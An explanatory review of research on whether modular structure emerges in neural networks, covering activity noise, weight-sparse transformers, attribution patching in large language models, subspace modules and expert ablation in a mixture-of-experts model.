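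Linear networks without biases stayed mixed even with noise proportional to activity. For example, two linear neurons might receive two uncorrelated inputs, x and y, with equal variance and an average of zero. Each neuron adds a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. This product is 1 for each neuron whether the pair carries x and y separately or carries (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, so separating the inputs does not reduce the penalty.

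Qian and colleagues found that linear networks did become modular when only one input was ever nonzero at a time and the variance of the noise was proportional to activity. The calculation then uses the absolute values of the incoming weights instead of their squares, so the total is still 2 for the separate neurons but 2√2, or about 2.83, for the mixed ones.

Other tasks required some mixing. If two inputs had to be combined before the functions acted on them, the network combined them in its first layer and kept four separate groups afterwards. If the combining came last, only the final layer mixed the channels. The penalty therefore led the networks to mix channels only where the task required it.

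Dropout is a common technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. If a neuron has activity h and dropout silences it with probability p, the average squared error this introduces is ph², so dropout is a kind of noise that grows with activity. Qian and colleagues found that dropout with p = 0.05 produced modular connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* had already reported that image networks were much more modular when trained with dropout. Engineers use dropout to prevent overfitting, not to save resources, so modules in a network trained this way may owe more to tolerance of noise than to efficiency.

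### Modules with no added cost

Some networks develop separate systems for different tasks under ordinary training. Béna and Goodman cite a 2022 study in which Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, which suggests that the two need different features. A network trained on both developed largely separate systems for them, although its training did not penalise connections. Networks also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

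This result counts against the claim that functional modules require a connection cost. Other kinds of efficiency, such as faster learning, could also explain it, but interference between the two jobs explains it at least as well, because the jobs seem to need different features.

The form of a network's input can matter as much as its tasks. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi studied tasks in which the right response to a stimulus depends on the context. They distinguish explicit modules, in which single neurons specialise, from implicit modules, in which only the population as a whole does, like the subspaces that Saha and colleagues found. Explicit modules formed only when the activity patterns representing the stimuli started in a particular arrangement, or geometry.

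A small example shows how geometry can have this effect. A network receives an object's colour and shape, each coded as 1 or −1, and a context signal c. It must report the colour when c = 1 and the shape when c = −1. If these arrive as three separate numbers, no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in every case, so the network needs a hidden layer. Four ReLU neurons are enough. They compute

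- colour + c
- −colour + c
- shape − c
- −shape − c

and output zero whenever the result is negative. The first two are active only in the colour context and the last two only in the shape context, so the neurons form two explicit modules. Now suppose that the input instead has eight neurons, one for each combination of colour, shape and context. Each can connect to the output with a weight of 1 or −1, whichever is the right answer for that combination. The task is the same, but no neuron has to specialise in a context. As with the range condition of Dorrell and colleagues, the data help to determine which structure is the efficient one.

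Johnston and Fusi found that explicit and implicit modules both allowed networks to learn new tasks quickly and to handle new stimuli without further training. Modular geometries made it easier to learn new contexts related to old ones, while less structured geometries made it easier to learn unrelated ones. So if efficiency means learning speed, whether modules are efficient depends on what the network has to learn next.

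### Language models with very sparse weights

Most of these networks are tiny. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, put much stronger pressure on the connections of small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

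They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other neuron and channel was frozen at its average activity. At a similar loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models, which have no such limit. The comparison needs similar losses because a less capable model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

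The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, the part of a transformer that brings information forward from earlier text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the closing mark belongs.

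Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Such circuits come close to being modules. Gao and colleagues showed that a circuit can do its task with the rest of the model frozen, and that deleting the circuit badly damages performance on the task. But neither test measures whether deleting the circuit leaves other abilities intact, which a double dissociation would require. The main parts of the quotation circuit may also serve other functions, since the circuit uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. In the more complicated circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

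Sparse weights may also not be the only cause, because the "weight-sparse" models kept only about a quarter of their neurons' activities at each point. Gao and colleagues found that some limit on activity helped beyond the limit on weights, though too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between ability and small circuits. Qian and colleagues obtained modules by penalising activity but not by penalising absolute weights, so the limit on activity may have contributed more than one would expect from such a mild limit.

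A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each had an understandable role. The fraction was far smaller in dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Whether structure that costs more to train can be efficient

Gao and colleagues estimated in 2025 that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, if a dense model trains in one day, a comparable sparse model would take between three months and almost three years on the same machines.

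Sparse networks, whose weights are mostly zero, are inefficient to train partly because of hardware. Graphics processors multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and a zero in a block takes as long to process as any other number. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built for these blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its more flexible circuits. Based on these speeds alone, using the flexible circuits to skip the zeros would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. But moving scattered numbers also takes time, and Gao and colleagues found that the flexible circuits were faster in practice only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

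Training sparse models is also inefficient. The standard procedure calculates updates for every weight, because a weight that is now zero might later be among those kept. Many neurons also become permanently inactive. Better methods could reduce these inefficiencies, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match dense ones even on specialised chips, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space that a dense design could use for arithmetic.

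The sparse circuits are efficient in connections but very inefficient in computation, so I think it is fair to call them efficient only if the resource is named. Gradient descent in a dense model has no term for computing time, and a zero weight takes as much time as a large one, so saving computation cannot explain why training produces one set of weights rather than another. Without pressure to limit connections, training reached the same loss with circuits 16 times larger. In a brain, a missing connection needs no material or energy, so the same sparse wiring might save both.

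Training that takes more computation or data can be worthwhile if the resulting network saves enough later. The sparse language models don't save computation later, because they also take more computation to run. The argument is stronger for modules that speed up later learning. Qian and colleagues estimate that a flexible learner needs a number of examples proportional to D × m^D to discover D separate functions, where m is the number of examples it needs for one. A learner that already has the right modules could need as few as m. If m = 10 and D = 4, and ignoring constant factors, the flexible learner needs 40,000 examples, while the one with the right modules could need as few as 10.

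They tested a smaller version of this advantage by building the separation into the wiring. The networks had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in two opposite quadrants. Most networks with a separate block for each input also predicted the other two quadrants correctly, while fully connected networks did not. About two or three in 20 of the modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.

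Using 40,000 examples at the start would make sense for a learner that faces thousands of related tasks, but not for one that faces a single task. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution took the place of this initial learning for brains, many of whose modular circuits form before or soon after birth. An artificial network trained once from random weights has no such evolutionary history, so it must develop any modules from its own training data.

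## Specialised neuron groups in language models and how they form

Large language models also start from random weights, but they learn from far more varied data than any of these networks, usually with no limit on their connections. In the human brain, largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and reading code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) investigated whether six large language models divide the same four kinds of work among different neurons.

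### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

Attribution patching compares a model's activity on two nearly identical prompts that have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A language model gives every next word a score, so the score for "are" minus the score for "is" measures how strongly the model favours the plural verb.

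The direct way to test a neuron is activation patching: run the model on the singular prompt, set that one neuron to the activity it had on the plural prompt, and see how much the lead of "are" grows. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the study has about 2.3 million of them. Attribution patching estimates all the results together:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × slope.

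The slope is the rate at which the lead changes as the neuron's activity changes. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that gradient descent uses, gives the slope for every neuron.

If a neuron has an activity of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and its slope is 0.4, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron with activities of 9 and 1 but no influence on the verb has a slope of zero, so its score is also zero. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two prompts and the answer depends on that activity.

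The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the two activities. If the first neuron's effect levels off after half a unit, its true effect is 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the slope starts near zero and rises later, the method may miss the neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a way to flag and correct unreliable scores. Han and colleagues used the scores to choose neurons, then tested them by changing their activity directly.

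### Overlap and ablation in six models

The study used 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning, eight in language, and nine each in physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of many pairs of prompts. One arithmetic pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16. One physical pair replaces a flashlight pointed at charcoal with one pointed at a steel blade, which changes the right answer from "absorbs" to "reflects". The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from four families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs it answered correctly in both versions, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% that guessing would achieve.

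For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks therefore shared about 23% of their listed neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains, both far more than the 0.1% expected by chance. Even tasks in the same domain relied mostly on different top neurons.

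In every model, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. The groups occupied the same middle and late layers, although the language neurons also appeared in early ones. The division is therefore functional, and the study did not test whether the connections between neurons are divided the same way.

Han and colleagues ablated the neurons listed for one task while the model did another. They replaced these neurons' activity with the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the losses from ablating each domain's neurons.

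| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the averages because its 20 tasks account for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the same-domain loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points, which is still about eight times the cross-domain loss. The evidence is weakest for a social group. The difference between its same-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant, and ablating other domains' neurons reduced accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the loss from ablating social neurons.

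This kind of ablation also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, in addition to removing the neuron's contribution. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity. The same-domain losses shrank to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning. The loss on other domains' tasks was 0.6 points in each case. The losses were still larger within each domain than outside it, but the model could evidently do most of its physical and social reasoning without the listed neurons.

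The groups also become less distinct as the lists get longer. When the lists included the top 5% of neurons per task, they overlapped by 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, ablating these neurons reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, compared with 18.3 and 2.0 points for the top 0.1%. The most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while many of the less influential ones serve several domains. Lists of single neurons would also miss any modules that occupy subspaces, like those Saha and colleagues found.

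### Prompts, answers and the choice of tasks

The prompts themselves might create the groups, since physical tasks mention materials and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. It passed 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, which is worse than guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but excluding the language tasks reduced this ratio to 1.6.

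This comparison suggests that a model must be able to do the tasks before all four groups appear. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models and was not trained to follow instructions. Attribution patching also has little difference to measure when a model responds almost identically to both prompts.

Han and colleagues also compared neuron overlap with several measures of prompt similarity. They had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups and scored how well the groups matched the intended domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. After the researchers controlled for that measure, the neurons for tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than those for tasks in different domains, but only by 0.14 standard deviations.

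These controls covered the prompts but not the answers. Attribution patching scores neurons by their effect on the choice between two answer words, just before the model produces one. Two arithmetic tasks may therefore share neurons partly because both end in a number, and two grammar tasks because both end in a singular or plural noun. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, used the same method on synthetic prompts in a much smaller model and found that changing the answer word replaced about 85% of the top neurons. The percentage may differ for real tasks, but the result shows the need to control for answers. Similarly, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) reported that weight sharing in small networks depended mostly on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs, and less on whether they required the same computation.

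The format of a task may matter too. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a common template with two worked examples. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They found that the important neurons differed between multiple-choice and free-response versions of similar material.

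Han and colleagues chose the tasks to match four brain networks, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in brain scans. Tasks from four sharply different areas are more likely to form four groups than a random sample of the tasks language models do, many of which mix several kinds of reasoning. The main experiments used only instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues cite evidence that this training largely preserves a model's circuits, but their own results can't show at which stage of training the groups formed.

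### Metabolic cost or interference

Saving energy is a plausible reason for the brain to have modules, since it uses about a fifth of the body's energy and can use less by activating only a few neurons for each kind of task. Han and colleagues point out that similar groups form in language models, although nothing in the loss penalises the number of active neurons. They conclude that specialisation does not require pressure to save energy, and that the need to avoid interference may be enough to cause it.

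The first conclusion is reasonable about metabolic energy, if the groups are real, but it doesn't rule out other efficiency pressures. Weight decay and limited width both push a network towards efficiency, although neither gives much reason to expect a separate group for each domain. Training can also reduce activity without an explicit penalty. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of neurons with nonzero activity in T5, an older language model, fell from about 50% before training to about 3% afterwards.

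Li and colleagues tried to explain this sparsity by changing the training data of an image model. Its activity stayed sparse when they assigned the labels at random, replaced the images with noise, or generated so much data that no example repeated. In a simplified network, they showed mathematically that the first steps of gradient descent reduce activity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar tendency in newer models, although their neurons rarely output exactly zero.

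A model could use 3% of its neurons on each input and still draw them from the same pool for every domain, so sparse activity alone doesn't make it modular. But Dorrell and colleagues, in theory, and Qian and colleagues, in experiments, found that pressure to keep activity low can separate functions. Language models may face this pressure even without an explicit penalty on activity in the loss.

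Han and colleagues describe two kinds of interference that specialised neurons could prevent. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deductive, social and physical reasoning at once, and their signals could interfere with each other if they shared neurons. During training, an update that improves one kind of reasoning could also make another worse.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, studied when networks share internal codes between tasks and when they keep them separate. Their networks were for a simulated drone that receives a GPS position and a camera image. From either input, the drone can report a location or a type of object, which makes four tasks. A network can encode each input once and use that code for both outputs, which needs fewer neurons and speeds up learning.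 But if the drone has to report a location from the GPS signal and an object from the image at the same time, each input's code also reaches the output meant for the other. Networks that practise one task at a time tend to develop shared codes, while those that practise several at once develop separate ones.

This is good evidence that interference can separate functions, because the separate codes are less efficient in both neurons and learning time. It is less clear how much interference explains in language models. They produce one word at a time through a single output, so the interference would have to occur inside the network, and nobody has measured how often ordinary text requires several kinds of reasoning for the same word. Han and colleagues varied neither interference nor efficiency pressure, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. A direct test would be to train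 models of the same size with the same weight decay, and vary only how often the text combines different kinds of reasoning.

Alternatively, the groups may reflect divisions in the training text. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) measured the share of each neuron's activity that occurred on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one type of text. Disabling the 2% of neurons most selective for a type made the model much worse at predicting that type but hardly affected its predictions of the others.

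Armstrong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with four academic areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed the 60% threshold, even though a simple classifier could identify the area from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. They propose that Chinese and code use such different tokens that training on them mostly changes different weights, while questions about biology and physics share much of their wording, so training on them changes the same weights. If they are right, specialised neurons can form without making the model more efficient or preventing any harm to its performance.

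Armstrong and colleagues did not test this by training models on altered text. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for separate groups for physical and social reasoning, since Han and colleagues posed both in everyday English. The two studies might disagree partly because one selected neurons by their activity and the other by their effect on the answer. However, when Armstrong and colleagues disabled the code neurons, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 points, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics and code share neurons.

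### Overlap before training begins

Han and colleagues examined only models that had finished training. Li and Li trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step. They did two runs and followed the longer one for about 165 steps, or roughly 350 million tokens, which is only the very beginning of normal training. They listed the top 1% of neurons for each of eight language, four physical and two social tasks.

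Li and Li's main results concern two grammar tasks in which a noun has to agree with a word such as "that" or "those". One uses regular nouns, such as "boy" and "boys", and the other uses irregular nouns, such as "axis" and "axes". As a baseline, they took the average overlap between these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun. This overlap was 4.2% after the first training step. Before any training, the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15.3% of their listed neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline.

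That initial overlap cannot be a result of efficiency. Training favours efficient structure by changing weights in response to errors and penalties, and the weights were still random at this point. Avoiding interference can't explain the overlap either, because the network had not yet learned anything that could interfere. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* discusses similar observations in vision, where networks with random weights can already do some useful image processing.

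The overlap may come largely from the prompts. Both tasks swap the same words, such as "that" and "those", so the swap affects the same random weights in the same way. The adjective version may differ because of where the swapped word appears. In this model, first-layer neurons receive only the current token. Just before the answer, that token is "that" or "those" in the first two tasks, but in the third it is an adjective that stays the same. The first-layer neurons therefore respond identically at that point to both of the third task's prompts, and Li and Li found that their scores were exactly zero. In the other two tasks, 39% to 45% of the listed neurons were in the first layer. Li and Li leave the cause open. When they inserted a random word in place of the adjective, first-layer neurons stayed on the lists. The position explanation is consistent with that result only if the inserted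 word differed between the two prompts.

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons whose activity predicted, for example, the meaning of an ambiguous word or whether a statement was true. Neurons that were good at the same kind of prediction formed groups in trained models but not in untrained models with random weights. These groups became fairly stable about 15% of the way through training, while individual neurons took until about 75%. The overlap that Li and Li found before training may therefore be specific to pairs of nearly identical prompts.

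During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks grew mainly in two jumps. In the longer run, it stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps, then rose by 6.7 percentage points in one step. It then fluctuated between 24% and 44% before rising by 15.4 points at step 80, to between 53% and 61%. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. The two tasks overlapped strongly throughout, but the neurons they shared mostly changed. Only 10% to 22% of the neurons listed at step 85 had been listed after the first step.

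Efficiency could still have contributed to this growth. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, since the size of the weights changed by less than 1%. The evidence for interference is mixed. In one run, the updates that different tasks required began to conflict as the tasks shared more neurons, and agreed again after the shared group shrank. In the other run, the conflict was much weaker. Avoiding interference would explain why different tasks separate, but not why similar tasks came together in the jumps. Overlap between domains also increased, from 6.0% to 17.8% between grammar and physical tasks, measured as in Han and colleagues' study.

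Li and Li report that overlap departed from the baseline only in the domain the model was learning. The model improved on language but barely changed on the physical tasks, which overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks in other domains, apart from a brief burst around step 20. This fits the GPT-2 result, in which the groups also depended on ability. However, the finding can only show how overlap grows, because overlap between the two grammar tasks was already well above the baseline before the model had learned anything.

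The smallest model that Han and colleagues studied is almost 60 times as large as Li and Li's, and it had finished training. Li and Li's two runs also differed in numerical precision and possibly in other settings, so the differences between them are hard to interpret. The jumps come from a single pair of very similar tasks, and the baseline comes from two other pairs with the same grammatical construction. The experiment therefore shows that some overlap can exist before learning, but not how much of the grouping in large models is already present at that point. Running the 46 tasks on untrained copies of the six large models would measure this directly.

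## How the verdict on modularity depends on the measurement

Researchers have searched most closely in recurrent networks for the subspace modules that don't show up in lists of single neurons. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, like remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied across the trials of each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles into clusters. Some clusters were specialised. For example, disabling one mainly harmed tasks that required responding in the direction opposite a signal.

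Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its activity. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is never negative and keeps growing with the input, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. Yang's group compared 256 combinations of settings. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU neurons formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh neurons, or a version of tanh that cannot go negative, formed only two, the fewest the method could return. Penalties on weights and activity made less difference.

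These results fit the efficiency explanation only partly. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, neurons separate functions if their activity is penalised and cannot go negative. The non-negative tanh neurons met the second condition but mostly formed no more clusters than ordinary tanh neurons. The penalties may have been too weak to have an effect, but the clusters in softplus networks depended little on the penalties.

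### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Saha and colleagues trained similar networks on 11 of these tasks and compared two that need different computations. One requires a response in the opposite direction from a signal, and the other requires the network to report the stronger of two signals. To measure how far a neuron favours task A over task B, they used a score from the 2019 study:

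(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

A neuron counted as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of neurons were specialised in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks.

They then looked for modules at three levels. At the strictest level, each task must have its own neurons. At the next level, each task must have its own subspace after a rotation of the axes that describe the layer's activity. The third level allows any linear map that can be reversed, including maps that stretch and shear the axes, up to a limit. To test a proposed pair of modules, the researchers removed one at every moment while the network worked, then did the same with the other. They summarised the results in a double-dissociation index:

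DDI = max(0, min(T₁, T₂) − max(C₁, C₂)).

T₁ and T₂ are the accuracy losses on the two tasks when the researchers remove each task's intended module. C₁ and C₂ are the losses when they remove the other task's module. The index is above zero only if the smaller of T₁ and T₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

A two-neuron example shows how a rotation can change the result. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1, and the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The network computes the sign of a from the sum of the two activities and the sign of b from their difference. With neuron 1 disabled, both answers are right whenever a and b differ. When a and b are equal, the remaining activity is zero and the network's answers are random guesses. Accuracy on both tasks therefore falls from 100% to 75%. Disabling neuron 2 lowers accuracy by the same amount, so all four losses are 0.25 and the index is 0.

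Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates equal to a and b. Setting the first to zero and rotating back leaves b/√2 in neuron 1 and −b/√2 in neuron 2. Their sum is zero, so the network can only guess a, but their difference still gives b. Setting the second coordinate to zero instead removes b and preserves a. The intended losses are now 0.5 and the unintended ones 0, so the index is 0.5, even though the network and its activity have not changed.

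Some codes need the third level. For example, if neuron 1 carries a + b and neuron 2 carries b, subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's recovers a. No rotation separates a and b exactly, because the direction that depends only on a (neuron 1 minus neuron 2) is not at right angles to the direction that depends only on b (neuron 2 alone).

The table gives the index at each level. The last column comes from a different task, in which tanh networks receive noisy motion and colour inputs and a context signal that indicates which one to report.

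| Level | Softplus, two tasks | Tanh, two tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | About 0 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 | About 0 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The same tanh network therefore has no modules at the level of neurons but fairly clear ones at the level of subspaces. The columns are not directly comparable, because the highest possible score depends on how often guessing would be right. In the motion and colour task, the networks are right 87% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, so damage that leaves a network guessing lowers accuracy by only 37 points. In one set of measurements, removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The index is then 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278, about three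 quarters of the practical maximum of 0.37.

The separation was still incomplete. Removing all activity outside the two subspaces reduced accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so the two tasks also relied on shared activity.

### Whether the search creates the separation

A search with enough freedom might find a split in any network. Saha and colleagues' method looks for two subspaces from which newly trained readouts can produce the right answers for the two tasks. It starts the more flexible searches from the results of the simpler ones and keeps whichever intermediate result comes closest to a double dissociation. This favours higher scores at the more flexible levels, although the final scores come from new trials. The score of zero for neurons in the tanh networks came from a simple ranking. When the researchers searched for the best grouping of neurons instead, the index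 rose to 0.08, which is the fairest figure to compare with the rotated score of 0.37.

Several controls show that flexibility alone does not produce a high index. In ten motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the axes by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and searches with shuffled correct answers averaged 0.010. The most informative control kept the correct answers but used pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger signal with and without a delay. Even with the best settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052.

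The shuffled answers are a limited control because they leave the search with nothing to find. They do not test how the search would behave in a network that holds both kinds of information but does not use them separately. In the two-neuron example, any code that places a and b along different lines passes the test at the general linear level, however thoroughly each neuron mixes them. Passing at that level may therefore mean little more than that the network represents two different quantities.

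The ablation makes the test somewhat more demanding, because a subspace can contain information that doesn't affect what the network does. In the motion and colour networks, the single directions that best predicted motion and colour did so accurately, but removing either one changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation appeared only with larger subspaces, about 15 of the 256 dimensions for each job.

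Ablation can mislead in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can occur when researchers copy the activity in a subspace from one example to another. The subspace may combine a direction that reflects the task but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Deleting such a subspace could create the same illusion. Suppose the activity is 4 along the ineffective direction and 0 along the dormant one, and the subspace is the diagonal between them. Deleting the activity along the diagonal subtracts 2 from each, leaving 2 and −2. The dormant direction now has a value it never normally takes, which may harm performance on the task even though neither direction contributed to it.

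The random-map and shuffled-answer controls would not detect this problem. The new readouts may make it more likely, since they can draw on information that the network doesn't use. The controls make it unlikely that the separation is purely an artifact of the search, but they don't prove that the network normally uses each subspace as a module.

Networks don't always develop subspace modules, either. Johnston and Fusi (2026) point out in *When and why modular representations emerge* that separate groups of neurons always imply separate subspaces, but a network can have neither. When the input mixed its variables thoroughly, their networks developed either separate subspaces or no modular structure, depending on how many tasks they had to learn. Input arranged in few dimensions leads to neuron-level modules.

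Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They checked whether images or sentences that were close together in a subspace shared the corresponding property, but did not damage the models. In one image model, Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared a style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 for rotated subspaces and 1.1 for groups of neurons. In the ResNet family of image models, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every level. These tests show that the information can be separated, which is weaker evidence than a double dissociation.

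### Six families of experts in Command A+

Mixture-of-experts language models contain parts that look like ready-made modules. These parts are small networks called experts, and a router selects which of them to use for each token. Cohere's Command A+, released in 2026, has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for any one token. Its router selects 8 of 128 experts in a layer, and one further expert is always active.

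Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of these experts serve particular languages or abilities. They recorded which experts the router used on different kinds of text, then chose the 16 experts most characteristic of each of six areas. They fixed these groups and their expected roles before disabling any experts, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

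The researchers then blocked one family at a time and measured the rise in the model's loss on text from each area. A rise of 1.80, for example, means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about six. A family counted as a module if blocking it did clearly more damage in its own area than blocking 16 random experts did, and at most a third as much damage in any other area as in its own. The table compares languages only with languages and abilities only with abilities.

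| Family | Damage in its own area (95% interval) | Threshold from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Registered rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Pass | Fail |
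| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | Not given | Fail | Fail |

Three families pass the registered rule, which uses the estimates themselves, but only Arabic passes the stricter rule, which uses the least favourable end of each interval. The paper's headline result of one module in six therefore depends on using the stricter rule instead of the registered one. A small difference can decide whether a family passes, since Spanish and code fall on opposite sides of the registered threshold by less than 0.01.

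The Spanish family of experts was selective on a standard set of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, blocking it also damaged performance on Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share only two of their 16 experts, and the study did not test whether those two caused the damage.

Whether the mathematics family looked selective depended on the measure. It looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. But when they had the model answer questions, blocking the family reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 points on a broad exam, so it no longer looked selective. Blocking the code family did not change accuracy on programming problems, but it raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of those problems and by 0.62 on the text of mathematics problems.

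The accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 exam questions, with one run of each. The 16-point drop in mathematics is a difference of four problems, and 60 programming problems are too few to rule out a modest drop. The results based on loss are firmer because they used 80 to 150 texts per area, although the random threshold comes from only about ten draws. The main tests used a compressed version of the model. With the full-precision version, the verdict was the same under the stricter rule, but Spanish changed from a narrow pass to a narrow fail under the registered rule.

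As a positive control, the researchers analysed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which earlier work had found to use different experts for languages and for tasks. Using the overlap measure from Han and colleagues' study, they found an overlap in Qwen3 of 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. That gap of 0.41 compares with 0.09 in Command A+, and it shows that their routing analysis can detect separate families. But the overlaps measure only which experts the router chooses, so they don't show that Qwen3's families would have passed the ablation test. The study also didn't include a model known to lack modules as a negative control.

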